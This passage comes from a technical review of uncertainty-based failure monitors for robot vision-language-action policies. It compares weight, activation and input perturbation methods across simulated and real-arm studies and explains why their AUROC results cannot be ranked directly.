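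**Changes to one trained network.** The monitor slightly alters the network's weights or internal activations and runs it on the unaltered observation. This imitates a set of separately trained models without the extra training. An older version, random dropout, switches off a random share of the network's units on each pass. On the rover, dropout detected fewer faulty networks than any of the image changes did, and it detected no other types of failure. Comparisons of the two approaches on the same recordings are rare, but this one tested only one way to alter a network, and the rover's network was tiny compared with VLA models.

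### Perturbing the weights of a VLA model

Lee and Har's weight perturbation has the best detection results of any method closely related to the input check. It works as follows:

1. Choose the part of the network to perturb. In π0.5, this is the part that processes images and text. The part that generates actions stays as it is.
2. Draw a random matrix for each chosen weight matrix, multiply it by the perturbation strength σ, and add it to the weights. Do this four times to get four altered policies, and keep the original as the fifth.
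3. Keep the same five policies for the whole rollout.
4. At each inference, give all five the same observation and the same starting noise.
5. Compute the disagreement score of the five action chunks.
6. Average the five most recent scores. The highest such average is the score of the rollout.

Each random matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it has low rank and takes fewer random numbers to generate. For example, a full 2,000 × 2,000 matrix takes four million random numbers, while the product of a 2,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 2,000 matrix takes 32,000.

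The method is based on the idea that many settings of the weights would fit the demonstrations about equally well. If nearby settings lead to different actions, the demonstrations don't determine the right action. Random matrices are only a rough way to find settings that fit equally well, because an altered policy may no longer fit the demonstrations.

Lee and Har tested the method with π0.5 on 12 LIBERO-PRO suites of 500 rollouts each, 6,000 in total, and then on a real arm that put a cup in a box. They had trained the arm's policy with a green cup and tested it with a black one, in 30 successful and 20 failed attempts. The AUROCs for separating failed from successful rollouts were:

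| Monitor | 12 simulated suites (average) | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |

The cleanest comparison is with the variance of sampled actions, because the two methods differ mainly in what they vary. Perturbing the weights did better in all 12 suites. Sampling tended to raise alarms earlier, on average 49 percent of the way through a rollout compared with 56 percent, but these averages don't cover exactly the same suites.

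Perturbing the weights beats entropy on average only because of three of the four suites in which objects had moved, where it averaged about 0.83 and entropy about 0.72. Over the other nine suites, entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.885 against 0.878.

On the real arm, random network distillation was clearly the best detector. It trains a small network to match the output of a fixed random network on features from successful rollouts. The match is worse on unfamiliar features, so the error measures novelty. Lee and Har suggest that novelty worked well here because the arm had only one task in a fixed setting, so anything unusual was likely to matter. In simulation, the same detector's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 across suites.

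With 20 failures and 30 successes, an AUROC near 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the real-arm results don't show that perturbing the weights beats sampling. Lee and Har computed all these scores after the runs, so no alarm stopped the arm.

Another version of the method adds the random noise to the network's internal activations instead of its weights. For a layer that computes *W* · *h* + *b* from activations *h*, adding noise *e* gives

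*W* · (*h* + *e*) + *b* = *W* · *h* + (*b* + *W* · *e*).

This amounts to a random change in the constant term *b*. As with the weights, Lee and Har keep the same noise for the whole rollout. On eight suites with moved objects or new surroundings, this version averaged 0.858, compared with 0.791 for sampling. Because two quite different ways of disturbing the network improved on sampling by similar amounts, the gain is less likely to depend on some detail of the random matrices.

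### Long rollouts score higher

All of these rollout scores are biased upward for failures. A rollout's score is the highest value it reaches, and failed rollouts usually last longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out, so they have more chances to reach a high value. Suppose a monitor produces independent random numbers, and failures last 35 checks and successes 20. The highest of the 55 numbers from one failure and one success is equally likely to be any of them, so the failure scores higher with probability 35/55, and this worthless monitor has an AUROC of 0.64.

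Lee and Har partly address this by computing scores from only the first 70 percent of the maximum episode length as well. On the eight suites, the average then fell from 0.858 to 0.785 for perturbed activations and from 0.791 to 0.729 for sampling. Scores may have dropped because the shorter window removes some of the bias, or because it removes the moments when failure is most obvious. The advantage of perturbed activations over sampling hardly changed, so the bias probably doesn't explain it. The lower figures are a better guide to how well the method would work as an early warning.

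### Comparisons from late 2026

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues compared nine uncertainty scores for SmolVLA on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Some measured the disagreement between two separately trained policies, others measured the spread of one policy's predictions, and two new scores measured how far an observation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's internal features. All nine used only the first observation of each attempt, before the robot moved.

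Across whole tasks, the number of demonstrations each task had in the training data tracked its failure rate more closely than the uncertainty scores did. The rank correlation with failure rate was 0.82 for the demonstration count, 0.77 for the better of the two new scores, and 0.75 for the best two-policy score. The uncertainty scores had mostly picked out the tasks that the policy hadn't trained on.

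Within a task, the scores were much weaker predictors of failure, with an AUROC of 0.61 for the better of the two new scores and 0.55 for the best two-policy score. This is partly because outcomes depended on chance. After the policies had received some demonstrations of each task, about 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed from the first image can predict. A monitor that keeps checking during the attempt has more information, though this experiment doesn't show how much that would improve its predictions.

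Keller and colleagues also altered the observations, as a test separate from the monitor itself, to see which changes the scores detected. The mild camera noise left SmolVLA's success unchanged, but a score that used only the wrist camera's features still separated noisy from clean images with an AUROC of 0.82. A monitor using that score would raise false alarms when the camera became slightly noisy.

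The same noise had much less effect on scores computed closer to the policy's action. A new score based on the part of the network that generates actions had an AUROC of only 0.59, as did disagreement between two policies. The policy has apparently discarded much of the harmless noise by the time it generates an action. This supports comparing actions instead of images, although Keller and colleagues didn't test disagreement across perturbed copies of an image.

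The scores had some value as warnings. Across all the alterations, those that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. However, some changes that the best score detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while some scene changes that it detected only moderately reduced success by about 40 points.

In *Coherent Moment Propagation* (November 2026), Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues replace Lee and Har's random changes with changes that fit the training data. They estimate how far each weight in the policy's last layer could move without making the policy fit its demonstrations much worse, then calculate how much the action chunk would vary over that range of weights.

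Their main theoretical result concerns flow-based policies, which build an action in many small steps. An earlier method, BayesDiff, in effect draws new weights at every step. Suppose there are *T* steps, each of size 1/*T*, and the uncertain weights give the velocity an error with variance *v*. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of the final action is

*T* · (1/*T*)² · *v* = *v*/*T*.

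If the same weights apply throughout, the errors add up in full, and the variance is

(*T* · 1/*T*)² · *v* = *v*.

With ten steps, the independent version gives a tenth of the true uncertainty, and with 100 steps a hundredth. Real policies are more complicated because each step also changes where the next one starts, but Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's uncertainty shrinks toward zero in the same way. In simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6 to 23 percent of the correct variance, while their method came within 0.2 percent of it. Each weight perturbation should therefore stay fixed while the policy generates an action, as in Lee and Har's method.

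The failure-detection tests ran π0.5 on nine simulated tasks that it completed 30 to 70 percent of the time. The better version of the perturbation method classified 79.4 percent of rollouts correctly, more than any other method that needs only one trained policy. On a second set of simulated tasks with a smaller policy, pairs of separately trained policies did better than the perturbation method. None of the failure-detection tests used a real robot.

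They also found that a weight perturbation can miss a problem completely if it affects the wrong part of the network. When they made π0.5's instructions vaguer, uncertainty from the last layer hardly changed, but it rose for nearly every method once they fed the policy's image and language features directly into that layer. The features that normally reach the last layer had apparently lost the information that the instruction was vague. Perturbing the input avoids this limitation because the change passes through the whole network.

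### Why the AUROCs can't be ranked

The studies differ in what they varied, what they tried to predict and what access to the policy they needed:

| Study and monitor | What varies | What the score has to separate | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahato and Ren, action disagreement | Camera image | Steps just before a failure from other steps in failed episodes | Inputs and actions | AUROC 0.496 |
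| Ayerdi and colleagues, added noise | Camera image | Recordings that end off the track from normal laps | Inputs and actions | 6% and 8% of image-filter failures detected |
| Lee and Har, sampling | Starting noise | Failed from successful rollouts | Inputs and actions of a random policy | AUROC 0.814 |
| Lee and Har, perturbed weights | Weights | Failed from successful rollouts | Weights | AUROC 0.866 |
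| Keller and colleagues, two policies | Whole trained policy | Failed from successful attempts at one task, before they start | A second policy | AUROC 0.55 |
| Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | Last-layer weights | Failed from successful rollouts | Weights and some training data | 79.4% accuracy |

The results of 0.866 and 0.496 come from different tests, so they don't show that perturbing weights works and perturbing images doesn't. Lee and Har tested how well a monitor identified failed rollouts, while Mahato and Ren tested how well one detected an approaching failure. The policies, tasks and causes of failure also differed.

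Even with the same policy and the same question, AUROC depends more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of monitor. Lee and Har's weight perturbation had an AUROC of 0.640 on one suite and 0.958 on another, a difference about six times the average gap between weight perturbation and sampling. Keller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added altered images and instructions to their tests and trained new policies for them. The two-policy score's AUROC for failures within a task rose from 0.55 to 0.75, largely because some alterations, such as a blacked-out wrist camera, almost always caused failure.

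A fair comparison would run both kinds of perturbation on the same rollouts. Lee and Har's real-arm data would suit this well because they stored every input the policy received. Running the same policy on slightly shifted copies of the stored images would give a disagreement score for each of the 50 attempts without moving the arm again.
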